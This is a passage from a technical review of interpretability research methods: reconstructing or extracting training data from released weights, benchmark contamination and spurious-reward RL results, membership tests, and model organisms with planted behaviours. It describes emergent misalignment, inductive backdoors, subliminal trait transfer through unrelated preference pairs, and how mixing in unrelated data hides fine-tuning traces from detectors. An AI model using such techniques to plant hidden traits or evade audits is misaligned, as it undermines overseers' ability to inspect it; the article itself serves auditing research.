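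In fine-tuning, many different subsets of the data can have the same effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained the OLMo 3 7B SFT model on 5,900 examples of harmful career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a broader set of questions were harmful. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Yet training on only a random 5% of the examples produced roughly the full effect.

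The most influential examples also differed between models, and scores worked best on the model used to compute them. A ranking from OLMo can therefore suggest what to look for in Llama's data but can't replace a ranking for Llama. More generally, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the data.

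### How SELECT works backwards from the weights

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SELECT, a method for cases where the base and fine-tuned weights are public but the fine-tuning data is not. SELECT searches public text for examples such that training on them would move the base model in the same direction as fine-tuning did.

A step of gradient descent on a text x changes the weights by −η∇L(x), where η is the learning rate. How well this step points from the base to the fine-tuned model is:

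score(x) = −∇L(x) · [W(final) − W(base)]

The paper prints this objective without the minus sign, which would favour texts that push the model the wrong way. Suppose fine-tuning changed two weights by 2 and −1. A text with gradient (−1, 1) scores −(−2 − 1) = 3, so training on it moves the base towards the fine-tuned model. A text with gradient (1, 1) scores −(2 − 1) = −1 and moves it away. The full method has five steps:

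1. Collect a pool of public text. For a classification task, let the fine-tuned model label each text.
2. Compute each text's gradient in the last layer only, and compress it to 4,096 numbers in a way that roughly preserves the scores.
3. Repeat this at several points on the straight line between the two models, because a text that helps at the start of training may not help later.
4. Build the selection one text at a time, judging the summed gradient of the whole selection. Taking the highest individual scores instead yields a thousand similar texts, which did worse than a random choice in most of the tests.
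5. Train the base model on the selection and compare it with the released fine-tuned model.

Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on three classification tasks and two Llama 3.2 models on web passages. They then selected 1,000 texts from a pool of 10,000, which contained none of the real training data. In the table, perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

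| Test | Random texts | SELECT | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics), accuracy | 65.62% | 80.05% | 88.32% |
| DBPedia (types of encyclopedia entry), accuracy | 40.15% | 59.91% | 88.01% |
| IMDB (film reviews), accuracy | 55.21% | 63.79% | 80.87% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, perplexity | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The selected texts did better than random ones in every test and came close to the real data in some. Part of the remaining gap may be due to quantity, since the models in the last column were trained on 10,000 examples. On the 1B model, however, choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity gave 2.63, almost the same result as SELECT, so the direction between the two sets of weights added very little there.

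These tests are also much easier than the cases that matter for weight-only models. Each fine-tuned model went through a single supervised stage, whereas the difference between Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version comes from several training stages. Preference training and RL use different gradients from those of the loss on a text, so a score based on that loss describes their contribution poorly. The method also assumes that the researcher knows which optimizer the developer used and for how many steps.

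WARP, a method from Huang and colleagues, has the easier goal of estimating the mix of topics in fine-tuning data. With GPT-2, its average error was 0.104 per topic, compared with 0.154 for guessing that all topics had equal shares. WARP requires a list of the possible topics and labelled samples from the same source as the training data. Nobody outside Meta has either for the company's post-training data, and Huang and colleagues leave multi-stage training to future work.

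### Why the selected text need not resemble the real data

Despite SELECT's success, its similarity scores don't suggest that it recovers something close to the original data. Morris and colleagues converted each text into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and calculated how far they would have to move one collection of vectors to turn it into the other. For the 3B Llama model, the distance to the real data was 1.331 for random texts and 1.329 for the selected ones, while perplexity dropped from 3.31 to 2.30. Vocabulary overlap stayed at about 85%.

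In a separate check, replacing the selected texts with actual training examples lowered the distance to 0.685, so the measure does respond to the real data. Morris and colleagues think the scores barely changed because the pool already resembled the training set. That is hard to reconcile with the distances, which were larger for the Llama models than in any of the classification tests.

In another comparison from the same paper, the model trained on SELECT's choices reached 81.8% on AG News when the pool consisted of AG News articles and 79.2% when it consisted of Wikipedia passages. For DBPedia, the corresponding figures were 60.3% and 59.4%. Anyone judging the candidate sources by the resulting model's performance would have had almost no reason to prefer the true source to Wikipedia.

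Sufficient data may not even mention the trait it produces. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) examines a method for selecting such data from ordinary preference pairs. A teacher model scores each prompt x, with its chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, by how much an added instruction s would change its preference between them:

w = [log P(y⁺ | x, s) − log P(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x)]

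The researchers keep the pairs with the highest length-adjusted scores and train a student model on them with DPO, without the instruction. The student then shows more of the trait described in s than it does after training on random pairs, even if the student and teacher are different models. The instruction affects only which pairs the researchers select, and the prompts are unrelated to the trait. Searching a dataset for text about the trait could therefore miss the examples that cause it.

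In principle, even a full record of the weights may not identify the data. For example, a model with one weight w might learn to predict a number y by minimizing the average of (w − y)². The gradient is 2(w − the average of y), so a dataset containing 1 and 3 gives the same gradient at every step as one containing 2 and 2, and both produce the same final weight. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves more generally that if each of two datasets can exactly replace the other at every training step, they can produce the same set of models.

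Finding exact substitutes for a real network's training data is much harder. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) tested methods for replacing training batches with different ones that produce nearly the same update. The errors were often several orders of magnitude larger than the normal variation between computers, so an auditor could detect the replacement. But that auditor has the weights before and after each training step, and the batch claimed to have produced the change. A weights-only release includes no individual steps to check, and substitute data can mislead a researcher by reproducing one mechanism rather than every weight.

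### Prompting a model to reproduce its post-training data

Researchers can also try to extract the training text from the model. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, researchers give an instruction-tuned model only the tokens that open a user's turn in its chat template and let it continue. The model then writes a user's message, often followed by an answer. Because developers usually introduce these tokens in post-training, the researchers expected the output to resemble post-training data.

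To check, they compared a million outputs from OLMo 2 13B with its public SFT data. For each output, they found the training example with the most similar embedding and counted a similarity above 0.95 as memorization. In one case, the model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with the same solution but different wrong answers. The embedding similarity was 0.986, while a letter-by-letter comparison gave 0.699 and would have missed the match. The researchers estimate that letter-by-letter comparisons undercount the extracted data by a factor of at least ten. They chose the 0.95 threshold by reading examples, so the amount of memorization they measured depends on their judgement.

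The chat template helped only moderately. In a smaller test, the average similarity to the closest training example was 0.892 with the opening of the user's turn and 0.857 with only the start-of-text token. The model was also more likely to reproduce SFT examples that resembled text in its pretraining or mid-training data. A match with the SFT set is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the example during SFT.

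The researchers then trained OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted and filtered examples instead of its original SFT data. The resulting model scored 60.5% on MMLU, compared with 61.2% when they repeated the original SFT. On a test of following precise instructions, it scored 50.3%, compared with 66.2%. The extracted examples reproduced much of what SFT had taught the model, but not all of it.

They also extracted RL data from Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, whose developers trained it from a Qwen2.5 base on public questions. Some of its outputs repeated training questions word for word, including one on dividing polynomials. This is surprising, because RL rewards the model's answers and doesn't directly train it to reproduce the questions. The model could have learned the questions during Qwen's pretraining, so the researchers compared it with its base. RL had made many of the questions more likely,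 raising the probability of some from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

The researchers could verify the extraction only for these two models, because checking it required public post-training data. They gave Qwen2.5 7B Instruct the same kind of prompt, and it produced a question about an error in Python's "zip" function and a worked solution to an infinite nested square root. They say only that these "resemble potential post-training samples". Without Alibaba's data, there is no way to tell whether each text is a copy of a training example, an altered copy, a mixture of several or something new.

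The match rate from OLMo 2 doesn't solve this problem, because Qwen's developers may have repeated their examples more or less often and trained on them for more or less time. A study of Qwen can report the kinds of text the model produces after this prompt and treat them as leads. If an output matches a long, unusual passage in a public dataset, that is evidence that the passage was somewhere in the training data, though the model might have learned it from a web page that copied the dataset or from another model's outputs. Membership tests check more systematically whether a passage was in the training data.

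Narrow fine-tuning leaves clearer evidence. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that differences in activations revealed the subject of a model's fine-tuning, even when the model was compared with its base model and the differences therefore included the effects of ordinary post-training. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes a method that recovers implanted facts from differences in output probabilities. The method also recovered a fictional character accidentally introduced by the model that generated the training data. In both cases, the fine-tuning concentrated on one subject and the researchers knew the right answer. A commercial post-training mix covers many subjects at once, so these methods may not work on it.

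### Possible, sufficient and actual sources

Suppose a researcher finds a direction d that makes Llama 3.1 8B Instruct add warnings to medical answers, and also finds a public dataset that contains many such warnings. The researcher could make three claims about the dataset.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs | Can weights alone support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible source | "This dataset could have contributed to d." | The text existed before Meta trained the model, and its examples score highly for d | Yes |
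| Sufficient source | "Training the Llama base on this dataset produces d." | Fine-tuning on the dataset and on a control set, then testing d in both models | Yes, for the recipe tested |
| Actual source | "Llama has d because Meta trained on this dataset." | Proof that Meta used the dataset, and retraining without it | No |

Evidence for a possible source is easy to find, so identifying one isn't very informative, but a researcher can still rule candidates out. For example, if the warnings in the dataset were first written after Llama's release, they can't be the source of d.

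Showing that a dataset can produce a mechanism is more informative if other data fails to produce it. The control set should have the same size and format but no medical warnings. A second dataset with warnings on another subject, such as electrical repairs, is also worth trying. If the model also acquires d from that dataset, the experiment gives no reason to single out the medical one.

Proof that Meta used the dataset would still not show that the mechanism came from it. Pythia trained on the repetitive files that sped up the formation of its induction heads, but the heads also formed without them. A developer's disclosure, such as the list of large public datasets that the EU now requires, can establish that a dataset was in the training data, but not that the mechanism depended on it.

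A reader can often spot an overstated claim by comparing its verb with the experiment. For example, a paper might claim that a mechanism "comes from" or "was learned from" a dataset because fine-tuning on that dataset produced the mechanism. This result shows that the dataset is sufficient to produce the mechanism, but not that the released model actually learned it from that dataset.

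## Checking whether the model had already seen the test material

Unknown training data can also undermine studies that make no claim about data. Contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, can inflate benchmark scores and change what an interpretability result means. Suppose a researcher disables some middle layers, finds that the model then fails at competition mathematics, and calls those layers a reasoning circuit. If the training data included the problems and their answers, the model may need those layers to retrieve memorized answers rather than to reason.

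Comparisons of a model before and after training have the same weakness. If reinforcement learning raises the model's score on problems it had already seen, the model may have become better at reasoning or only at recalling answers. Studies of Qwen2.5 encountered both difficulties.

### Rewards that should not have worked

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the RL method GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a public set of 500 mathematics problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

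| Reward | What earned it | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The original model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | A common wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

The random reward is the most surprising. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others sampled for the same question:

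A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

When a coin flip decides the reward, A averages zero for both good and bad answers, so the reward contains no information about mathematics. The random, incorrect and format rewards mostly failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

### Completing problems from their first words

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had already seen the test problems. They gave models the beginning of each problem, without a chat template, and let them continue with the most likely token at each step. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which asks for how many such n 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question.

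The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly from its first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than both models, Qwen scored 2% and Llama 1%. Qwen's much lower score on the newer problems is strong evidence that its training data included many MATH-500 problems.

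To find out whether this explained the gains, Wu, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems with 1 to 20 steps. In separate runs for 5-step and 10-step problems, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on another 300. The answers often had many decimals, so the correct reward gave partial credit for coming close. Training with this reward improved the model steadily, until it outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random and incorrect rewards produced small, unstable gains at most, and inverting the correct reward made performance collapse.

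They conclude that contamination caused the gains on MATH-500. But besides being new to the model, their clean benchmark requires different skills, since it uses long decimal calculations instead of competition problems, and the reward was different too. Random rewards might therefore have failed on it even if Qwen had never seen MATH-500.

### Other explanations for the gains

Shao and colleagues point to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code while reasoning, even though it can't run the code. The model wrote Python in 65% of its answers before training and in about 90% or more after training with spurious rewards. Making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The gain from the format reward disappeared when that reward also required an answer without Python, but the incorrect reward still helped under the same restriction.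 The habit therefore accounts for some of the gains, but it doesn't rule out contamination, because the model could have learned it from worked solutions to the benchmark problems.

In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, which limits how far GRPO can change a token's probability, here to 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, while a token at 0.5 reaches its limit at 0.6. Random updates can therefore favour outputs that were already likely, such as Python code or a memorised answer. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that performance stayed flat under random rewards with two other RL algorithms, so the effect seems to depend on the algorithm.

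In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the clipping explanation. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and Qwen often improved with clipping turned off. Shao and colleagues had found no reliable gain without clipping, although their results varied with the random seed. Chen, Li and colleagues propose that strong models benefit from random rewards because most of their answers are already right. With random rewards, a version of Llama 3.1 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 before its training became unstable. However, they acknowledge that both the model's base and its teacher show contamination on that benchmark.

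*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer counterexample. It used the Operation puzzles from KOR-Bench, a benchmark designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama 3.1 8B completed any puzzle exactly from a partial prompt. Yet random rewards raised Qwen's score from 27.2% to 53.6% and that of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 60.4% to 69.2%. Spurious rewards can therefore help on a task with no sign of contamination. Some of Qwen's gain may come from learning how to present an answer, since the format reward alone added 10 points, compared with 55 for correct rewards.

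The starting scores may also have been too low. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 only restored the accuracy it had without the chat template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL should at least beat giving the pre-RL model a few worked examples, which is easy to do.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* gives strong evidence that Qwen had seen many of the problems, but weaker evidence that memorization explains the whole gain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, also considers the cause of the gain an open question because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

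### A proposed pathway for memorised answers

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, tried to locate memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training with spurious rewards and right afterwards. They then copied activations from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time. Copying from the MLP layers restored more correct answers than copying from attention, and the effect stayed high through layer 20 and dropped at layer 21. They propose that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a memorised answer and that later layers adapt to this signal.

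They also restored the original MLP weights in parts of the trained model and measured its accuracy on the leaked problems.

| MLP layers restored | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| None (the trained model) | 98% | 88% |
| 18–20 | 86% | 72% |
| 21–22 | 92% | 78% |
| Original model, for comparison | 78% | 50% |

In the last row, the original model got 78% of the MATH-500 questions right, although it had supposedly answered all of them wrongly before. If its answers vary between runs or prompts, the researchers may have selected many problems that it had answered wrongly only by chance. Their definition of "leaked" also doesn't require evidence that the model memorized a problem. They treat MinervaMath as contaminated, although Qwen could complete almost none of its problems in the partial-prompt test.

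Results on LiveMathBench, the clean benchmark, give the proposal some support. On problems selected in the same way, accuracy stayed at 70% whichever layers the researchers restored, though the whole benchmark has only 100 problems. In another test, they weakened selected neurons only when a probe at layer 19 flagged a prompt as leaked. The probe flagged 79 of 128 leaked MATH-500 problems and none of the 130 problems in AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, but a probe that had learned to recognise the style of MATH-500 might do the same.

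Qwen3-8B showed part of the pattern. It could complete benchmark problems, and the right answer appeared similarly in its middle layers, but copying activations produced no peak there, and its MLP weights changed most at layer 33. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B showed neither the memorisation nor the pathway. The study therefore locates layers that contribute to the gains in Qwen2.5-Math, but provides weaker evidence that those layers specifically retrieve memorised answers. A better test would use partial prompts to choose the memorised problems before training, and compare them with equally difficult problems that the model can't complete.

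### What membership tests can detect

Few models reproduce a text as readily as Qwen reproduced MATH-500. Membership tests look for weaker signs that a model was trained on a text, usually by checking whether the model assigns it unusually high probability. But models also assign high probability to predictable text that they weren't trained on. Many evaluations of these tests compared older texts from the training set with newer ones from outside it, so a test could succeed just by distinguishing the texts' dates or topics.

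In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) avoided this with a controlled experiment on OLMo 2 1B. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents, nearly all real text, matched by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert. They then repeated Ai2's 50-billion-token mid-training stage from the same starting checkpoint, with the same data in the same order except for the inserted documents. They used the model from Ai2's original run, which had not seen the inserted documents, as the comparison.

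For each document, they calculated the gain, meaning how much higher its average log-probability per token was in the new model than in the twin. The effect of training on a document is:

effect = gain(inserted document) − gain(held-out partner)

The researchers took 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents and inserted one document from each pair once. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs. The average effect was clear but small, at 0.0221 nats, which raises a token's probability by about 2%.

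A membership test has to work without information about which document belongs to which pair. The table shows how well tests performed with different reference models. Each test subtracts the reference model's probabilities to correct for a text's difficulty. AUC is the chance that a random inserted document scores higher than a random held-out one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the model was trained on a collection.

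| Reference model | AUC | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of the tests) | 0.566 | Not given |
| Checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 87 |
| Run with the same data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Twin | 0.767 | 13 |

Even with the twin, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of held-out documents caught only 3.8% of inserted ones. If 0.2% of the documents examined were in the training data, more than 99% of flagged documents would be false alarms. Short texts can be easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of arXiv papers. Repetition also helped. Detection of arXiv papers rose from 6% after one exposure to 79% after eight, though the figures for higher counts come from only about 100 pairs. Copies of popular benchmarks appear on many websites, so a model may have seen them many times.

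Training on related text can be mistaken for training on the test material itself. ArXiv papers that the researchers never inserted gained 0.0421 nats on average because the model had trained on other arXiv papers, whereas inserting a paper had an effect of only 0.0232 nats. When the researchers compared 13 uninserted arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. A model trained on a lot of mathematics could seem to have seen a mathematics benchmark if the comparison texts were about something else.

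Banaei and colleagues then put both models through Ai2's official post-training.

| After | Average effect, in nats | AUC with the twin | Inserted documents caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 0.0221 | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| SFT | 0.0155 | 0.731 | 3.7% |
| DPO | 0.0199 | 0.708 | 4.8% |
| RL | 0.0196 | 0.697 | 4.7% |

After RL, 89% of the average effect remained, so there was still evidence that the model had trained on the collection. That evidence still could not identify most individual documents, and the documents that stood out were often different from those that stood out before RL. The results also depend on putting the twin through the same post-training, which an outsider could not do for Llama or Qwen.

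Other studies are less encouraging about tests without such a twin. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that when benchmark material was added during SFT, later GRPO training made every detection method it tested less accurate. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probability-based signals are ineffective when contamination occurs during RL itself.

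A researcher who has only a model's weights usually has no close reference model for testing whether something was in the pretraining data. For suspected post-training data, the base model can serve as the earlier checkpoint, but it was the weakest reference in the OLMo experiment. A negative membership test is therefore weak evidence that a particular problem was absent from the training data.

### A procedure for a clean test

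1. Test partial-prompt completion before studying the model's internals. Use the first 40% and 60% of each problem, without a chat template, and include new problems as a baseline. Longer prompts can make the ending guessable: given 80% of each problem, Llama 3.1 8B completed 10% of AIME 2025. The test misses reworded or translated copies, and answers that the model remembers without remembering the question. A successful completion shows that the model remembers the problem, but not that the circuit under study uses that memory.

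2. Add problems written after the release of the exact model file. These can't have been in its training data, but they may closely resemble older ones. They may also be harder, so a lower score isn't proof of contamination. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports drops in performance on newer tests such as AIME 2025, while gains from SFT held up across benchmarks. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. It is also no longer new to models released in 2026.

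3. Generate variants and repeat the intervention on them. Replacing 2²⁴ with 2³⁶ in the earlier problem changes the answer from 7 to 8. If the model still answers 7, and the proposed reasoning circuit promotes that answer, the circuit is probably retrieving it. Success on variants rules out simple recall of the answer, but the model may still have memorised a method for that type of problem. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers, but stopped using code when they changed the story. Variants should also be about as difficult as the originals, which the generated arithmetic problems were not.

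4. Repeat the experiment on a model with searchable training data, such as OLMo. If its data doesn't contain the problems and the same circuit appears, the circuit doesn't depend on having seen them. The search can miss paraphrases: Banaei and colleagues looked for verbatim overlaps of at least 40 words, and many test questions are shorter than that. The comparison model must also be able to do the task. OLMo 2 7B scored only 9% on MATH-500 before RL in the experiments by Shao and colleagues, so failing to find a circuit there would reveal little about Qwen.

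## Fine-tuning released weights on data the researcher knows

Fine-tuning is the one training experiment that researchers can fully carry out on a model released as weights only. They have the starting weights and choose the new data and every setting, so they know what caused the differences between the original model and the fine-tuned one. Researchers use such experiments to test whether a kind of data can produce a mechanism. They also build model organisms, which are models fine-tuned to have a known property, and check whether an interpretability method finds that property.

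A positive result shows that the data can produce the mechanism, but not that it is the mechanism's actual source. The result also holds only for the starting weights used, because their unknown pretraining may determine whether the effect appears at all.

### Designing the experiment

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer low-intensity medication whenever a patient is Asian, whatever the clinical facts. They generated 1,500 multiple-choice cases with an Asian patient and always made the low-intensity option the target answer. That option was also clinically correct in half of the cases. The model could have learned to answer well without using the patient's race if the option had always been correct, and would have lost too much medical accuracy if it had always been wrong.

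Another 500 cases described patients of other races, with the clinically correct answer as the target. These cases discourage the model from recommending mild treatment to everyone. The researchers then measured how often the model chose the biased answer for Asian patients and for patients of other races.

A matched control dataset has a different purpose. The researcher uses it to train a second copy of the starting model, with the same prompts, format and settings but without the property under study. If m is the measurement of interest, the effect of the property is:

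effect = [m(treated) − m(start)] − [m(control) − m(start)] = m(treated) − m(control)

The starting measurement cancels out of the comparison with the control, but researchers still need it to see whether the control data changed the model too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained some models on the highest-voted answers to a set of chemistry questions and others on the lowest-voted answers. Both datasets made the models' answers to unrelated questions worse, though the lowest-voted answers had a larger effect. Without the highest-voted answers as a control, the researchers might have attributed the whole effect to bad advice.

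To test what post-training data can create, a researcher should start from the base model, since an instruction-tuned model may already have the mechanism. The instruction-tuned model is the better starting point for building a model organism that behaves like a deployed assistant.

Fine-tuning with several random seeds helps researchers avoid mistaking a chance result of one run for an effect of the data. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with different seeds and tested it on presidents and trigger phrases that they had left out of training. Some runs went from chance to perfect accuracy during the second pass through the data, while others stayed near chance. Performance on the training data looked similar in both groups, so it couldn't be used to tell them apart. Other results vary less with the training run. In *The Model Organism Lottery*,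 Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained one family of organisms with three orderings of the data and found little variation in most of their tests. Researchers can't know in advance how variable an effect will be, so both the treatment and the control need repeated runs.

The researcher must also choose between updating all the weights and training only LoRA's small added matrices. LoRA needs less memory, and removing the matrices restores the starting model exactly. But it restricts where and how the model can change, so full fine-tuning might produce an effect even if LoRA doesn't. When LoRA does produce an effect, which layers changed depends partly on where the researcher placed the matrices.

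The researcher should use the same prompts and scoring before and after training, and should include tests of abilities that the training was not meant to change. The researcher should also check how well each model learned its training data. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as training loss fell, so two datasets can seem to have different effects only because the model learned one more thoroughly.

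### Reading the training subject from unrelated text

Model organisms are useful for testing interpretability methods only if finding the planted property is about as hard as finding a real one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, from October 2025, showed that it is often much easier. The researchers studied 33 organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

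- 20 had learned false facts, such as wrong instructions for baking cakes, from synthetic documents.
- Six showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice leads to harmful answers on other subjects.
- Six played a guessing game in which they gave hints about a secret word.
- One had learned to prefer cats from lists of numbers that a cat-loving model had generated.

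Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, compares each organism with its starting model on text that has nothing to do with the training:

1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and record the middle layer's activations on the first five tokens.
2. At each token position j, average the difference between the fine-tuned activation y and the starting activation x: δⱼ = mean(yⱼ − xⱼ).
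3. Translate δⱼ into words. One way is to apply the model's own output layer to it. Another, called Patchscope, inserts δⱼ into a prompt that makes the model repeat tokens, and records which tokens it predicts.
4. Add a multiple of δⱼ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 unrelated prompts, using the largest multiple that keeps the text coherent.

For each type of organism and each model, the average share of top Patchscope tokens relevant to the training subject was between 20% and 80%. When the researchers steered a model trained on risky financial advice, it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by promoting high-growth stocks.

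They then gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which tried to work out what each organism had learned. A second model graded the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5. For the false-fact organisms, naming the subject earned a 2, and higher grades required specific facts, such as a recommendation to bake at 450 degrees. The table shows how often the agent reached two of the grades.

| What the agent could use | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
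|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences alone | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts to both models, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

With the activation differences, the agent was more than twice as good as the comparison agent at identifying the broad objective and, by the researchers' calculation, over 30 times better at identifying details. The second ratio is so large because the comparison agent almost never identified the details. Even with the differences, the agent missed most details in most organisms.

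The researchers suspected overfitting. Every training document was about the same subject, so a model could lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation along δ with the corresponding part of the starting activation:

y′ = y − [((y − x) · δ) / ‖δ‖²] δ

This made all three models the researchers tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary web text, as overfitting would suggest. The Gemma model got slightly worse on web text, but it also got slightly worse when the researchers replaced its activations along unrelated directions.

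### What the trace means for studies of post-training

When the researchers applied the same method to ordinary chat training, they found little or no trace of it. A tool that works on a narrowly fine-tuned model organism may therefore fail to find what Meta's post-training did to Llama. The researchers warn that these organisms may not be realistic substitutes for models with broader fine-tuning.

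The difference goes beyond the trace in the activations. In *narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum point out that a narrow dataset doesn't directly constrain most of a model's behaviour, so the model can develop odd habits that a broader mix would have prevented. They also suspect that narrowly trained behaviours are more fragile when the context changes. But they note that some companies fine-tune deployed models on narrow data, and the experiments are directly relevant to those models.

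Mixing in unrelated text weakened the trace. The researchers kept the number of documents about a false fact at 40,000 and added between 4,000 and 80,000 passages of web text. Even the smallest addition reduced the trace substantially, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition removed the trace almost entirely, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The researchers advise mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns what it should.

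A narrow organism's outputs alone may also reveal what it was trained on. The output-probability method from *Reading the Finetuning Prior* recovered more of the training content than the activation method and ran about 170 times faster. *Diff Mining* (2026) also compares output scores and is meant to work even when unrelated data has weakened the activation trace. A study that uses an organism to show the value of internal access should include one of these output methods as a baseline.

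### Finding the change with Delta-Crosscoder

Because ordinary crosscoders favour concepts that the two models share, they can miss the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. *Delta-Crosscoder*, from March 2026, reserves 80% of the latents for differences between the models and adds a term to the loss. If fⱼ is a latent's strength, and uⱼ and vⱼ are its output vectors for the starting and fine-tuned models, the new term is:

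‖(y − x) − Σ fⱼ(vⱼ − uⱼ)‖²

The sum includes only the reserved latents, so the shared ones can't account for the difference. To make the effects of fine-tuning more visible, the researchers had the starting model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000. They then ran both models on all of these texts, along with ordinary web pages and chats.

The Delta-Crosscoder paper tested its method on ten fine-tuned models: six with emergent misalignment, two with false facts, one with a secret word and one with a preference for cats. A crosscoder succeeded on a model if it had a latent that was most active on texts matching the fine-tuning and whose vector changed the model's behaviour when added to its activations. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and a crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six. BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or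 five, depending on the number of active latents and on which of two inconsistent counts in the paper is correct.

Delta-Crosscoder scored about as well as the activation-difference method on false facts and emergent misalignment. Both methods had perfect scores on the secret word, but Delta-Crosscoder did worse on the preference for cats. The comparison is rough because the researchers used the other method's best published scores instead of rerunning it under the same conditions.

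The dictionary's training text included the organism's fine-tuning data by default, which an auditor of an unknown model would not have. The researchers report that leaving this data out made no qualitative difference. They also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found no latent that seemed specific to either. This is an easy test because the two copies give identical activations on every text. A harder test would use a model fine-tuned on a matched control dataset, to show whether the method can distinguish the planted behaviour from ordinary effects of fine-tuning.

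Researchers studying the emergent misalignment organisms found that adding one latent's vector to the starting model also produced harmful answers. Part of the mechanism therefore existed before the fine-tuning, as with refusal directions that work in a base model.

### More realistic model organisms

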